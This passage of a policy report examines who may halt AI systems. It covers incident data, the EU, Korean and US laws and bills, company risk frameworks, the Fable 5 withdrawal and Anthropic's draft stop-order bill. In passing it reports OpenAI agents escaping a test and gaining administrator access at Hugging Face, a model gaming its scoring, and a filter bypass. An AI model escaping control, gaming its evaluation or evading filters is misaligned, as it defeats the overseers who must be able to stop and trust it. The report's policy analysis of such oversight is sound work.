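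OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had paused training twice by then, which suggests that its managers would sometimes accept the consequences of stopping. But both pauses followed an escape, and Robinson complains that the company waits for problems before acting. His preferred approach would also have a drawback, because experts from aviation or nuclear power have little experience of systems that change as quickly as these, but they could still have asked on 7 July what evidence showed that the agents would not escape.

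## Who may halt an AI system under company rules and law

After the July attack, OpenAI promised to clarify which staff may pause a run and who may approve a restart. People outside a company, such as a customer who has noticed a fault, a regulator or a judge, may also want to stop its system. Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging it.

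All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator, but not for an invoice agent bought from a software vendor. The operator can halt the payments and the vendor can cut off the model, but neither may have the right to make the other act, and the evidence is in a ledger the vendor never sees. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the same problem for any AI built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might be the one to shut it down.

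### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents using questions he had fixed in advance. He resolved their disagreements by set rules, deciding the hardest cases himself, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

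In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Withdrawing it afterwards did not count. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop. The other 241 incidents ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
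|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez also recorded whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but he classed either legal authority or technology as missing.

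| Type of harm | Incidents with something missing | Share where it was legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% |
| Informational | 286 | 83% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% |

Legal authority was the missing element in 506 of the 632 cases, but in only 5 of the 35 that involved agents or other highly autonomous systems. Those 35 cases usually lacked a technical means of stopping the system.

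"Legal authority" here covers both permission to stop a system and the power to make somebody else stop it. Perez coded deepfakes as a legal gap because no law required their removal and no remedy worked across borders. The company running the image generator could presumably have switched it off without anyone's permission. So most of the 506 cases do not involve an operator who wanted to stop a system but lacked the right to.

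The 340 unused stops are more relevant to human overrides. People did use an available stop in 241 other cases, so they seem to use one about two times in five. The true rate is probably higher, because a stop that prevented harm is less likely to be recorded in a database of harms.

The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, and a reader who thinks deepfakes are hard to screen out could count many of them as technical gaps. The evidence is much stronger that most recorded harms ran their course without a stop than that legal gaps were usually the reason.

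### What the laws provide

The table shows who could order a stop under the main laws and proposals, as of early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who may order a stop | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Passed, duties postponed | The organisation using the system, and the person it assigns to oversee it | A risk, as that organisation or person judges it |
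| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already happened |
| US FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | The Commerce Secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate in September | The developer | Left to the developer |
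| California's executive order | Awaiting recommendations | Undecided | Undecided |

The stop-button requirement in Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act applies to the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 26(5), the organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. That organisation relies on the provider's instructions and usually cannot inspect the model. National authorities can require a system to be withdrawn or recalled, and the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to withdraw it. However, Perez points out that no public authority may operate the stop control itself.

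The Act can also give the duty to a party with less control. A hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system can become the legal provider even though another company still runs the underlying model. The original company must then help the hospital meet the Act's requirements, but the Act does not mention help with stopping the system.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

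In South Korea, an agency head can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the same article of the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. Korea's newer AI law funds research into how the function might work. Vietnam has gone further, and Perez considers its law the most complete of those he surveyed. After a serious incident, companies there must suspend or recall a system where necessary, and state agencies can also require them to do so.

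**The United States.** The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

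The bill was a response to the Hugging Face attack but might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems offered to other parties, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were running on an unreleased model during a test. Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for ending one.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies. On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass it quickly, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His worry is reasonable because the bill is broadly worded, but size thresholds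 like those in the House bill would largely address it.

**California.** In an order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms and called for independent bodies to keep checking that they work. His office named four advisers five days later, according to Financial Express. No recommendations seem to have followed by early December. The state's existing law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but does not give the officials who receive the reports any power to halt the model.

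All these arrangements rely heavily on what the developer knows. Perez observes that none of them gives anyone the standing of a passer-by, who can stop an escalator because of what they see. An accountant who notices that an agent is paying the wrong people can suspend her own company's use of it, but she has no say in whether it keeps running at a thousand others. Whistleblower laws protect her only if she works for the developer and has a danger to report.

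### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks. Perez found that all three promise to hold back development or release in some circumstances, but that none sets out how it would halt a model already running.

- Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has three scenarios that depend on what its competitors are doing. In two of them it commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed".
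- OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical level of capability, until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.
- Google DeepMind would withhold a model whose remaining risk it judged unacceptable, a decision it makes before release.

OpenAI came close to its own limit in August, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but kept developing the model in isolated environments. That may have been consistent with the framework, since "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", but OpenAI chose the wording that determined whether development stopped. The company has since been rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

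These promises cover what the company will do, but an engineer who sees something wrong at two in the morning needs to know what she may do herself. Perez's comparison does not cover who decides inside each firm. OpenAI has given the most information. Its Control Room lets a researcher end a job, but neither CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* nor Raj reports whether she may end a colleague's job without asking, or whether a manager could overrule her.

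OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. When OpenAI resumed training after the September pause, it cut the models off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It has since made training without live internet access its general practice.

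Anthropic has delayed a model without an accident to prompt it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic itself will judge that progress. In February it had rolled back a training run after finding that the model was gaming its scoring, and in April it interrupted its work again. It disclosed neither interruption at the time, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the company stops or what makes it resume.

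Toyota workers know before a shift starts that they may pull the andon cord, and they know who will respond. A company could set out similar rules for its engineers on one page, naming who may pause a run without asking, who may overrule the pause and must record why, and who outside the team must approve a restart.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test so far of a government's power to halt an AI system came in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order barring foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The two were the same model, but Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, had filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The order came three days after that release and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reported, in an article Perez cites, that the company had 90 minutes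 to take Fable down.

The government's reason was that somebody had demonstrated a way around the filters. If the method had spread, anyone might have used a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software, and officials could not know how soon that might happen. The possible harm was great enough that even a modest probability of it would have justified a short halt.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The point about other models is the strongest. If attackers could switch to another product, halting this one would prevent little of the loss, so the threshold for stopping it should be higher. But the government never published a specific finding, and outsiders could not check either side's account of how dangerous the method was.

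The government's legal authority for the order was also doubtful. The order was an export control, which is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and the government did not publish it or state its legal basis. An executive order earlier that month had set up only voluntary testing and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

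The restart was more orderly than the stop. The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the government had validated Anthropic's new filter, according to Perez. American regulators handled the Boeing 737 MAX similarly. They grounded it on 13 March 2019, days after the second crash and before anyone had established the cause, and let it fly again only from November 2020, once they had specified the repairs each aircraft needed. But the airlines could read the grounding order and the conditions for lifting it, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate, and another company in its position could not look up what it would have to prove.

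OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request the same month, complying under protest. No law required it to agree.

### How hard a stop order should be to get

Anthropic proposed its own legal process in a draft federal bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

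To halt an AI model, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally sign a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. According to Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, the government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would prevent it. The judge would decide without deferring to the department. A stop order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Other federal agencies could not halt a model independently.

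The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, and the June order followed. Wiblin, who opposes the draft, concedes that hostile officials could use broad powers to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. Courts sometimes block stop orders that are too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. But the government issued a second ban to the same effect, and deepwater drilling permits fell sharply.

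Critics object mainly to how much the government would have to prove. Suppose a 45-day halt would cost the developer and its users $2 billion, and the feared attack would cost $100 billion. By the earlier formula, a halt is worthwhile once the chance of the attack passes 2 / (2 + 100), or about 2%. Wiblin doubts whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as "present or impending" under the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would have to consider the harm a stop order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of refusing one.

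The 2% depends on an honest estimate, though, and an official who wants to punish a company can always claim 2%. Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether somebody checks the estimate before or after the stop. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force while it waited. A later appeal would go to a federal court. Reviewing the order afterwards suits a system that is already causing harm. The Commerce Secretary could hardly have prepared a case in the half-day that OpenAI's agents took to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. Requiring a judge's approval first is much easier to defend when a release is still weeks away.

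The 45-day limit is consistent with Perez's view that emergency orders should expire unless the government shows a fresh need for them. But he would also have each order specify what the company must do to resume and who may certify that it has done so. Under the draft as Wiblin describes it, a model could return on the forty-sixth day with nothing repaired if the government failed to prove its case a second time.

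A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency review AI models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed agency could let models through without a finished review.

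Anthropic's draft would also have overridden much of the states' AI legislation, and critics read one clause as an attempt to stop states from halting models on their own. A spokesperson defended the draft as giving the federal government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The same report quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft within days. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court too, so that a single reluctant official could not prevent a stop.

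Amodei's essay of 30 November moved closer to the critics. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that he proposed testing and outside audits that could block unsafe systems, with minimum federal rules that states could exceed. He still opposes a general pause. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) says the government would hold the power to block systems. Neither report mentions whether a judge would first have to approve a block, which was the most disputed part of the October draft.

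The new Congress may settle who has the legal power to halt an AI model. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, joins the House leadership in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress. If they do, whether federal law leaves them the power to halt a model will matter more than it did in October.
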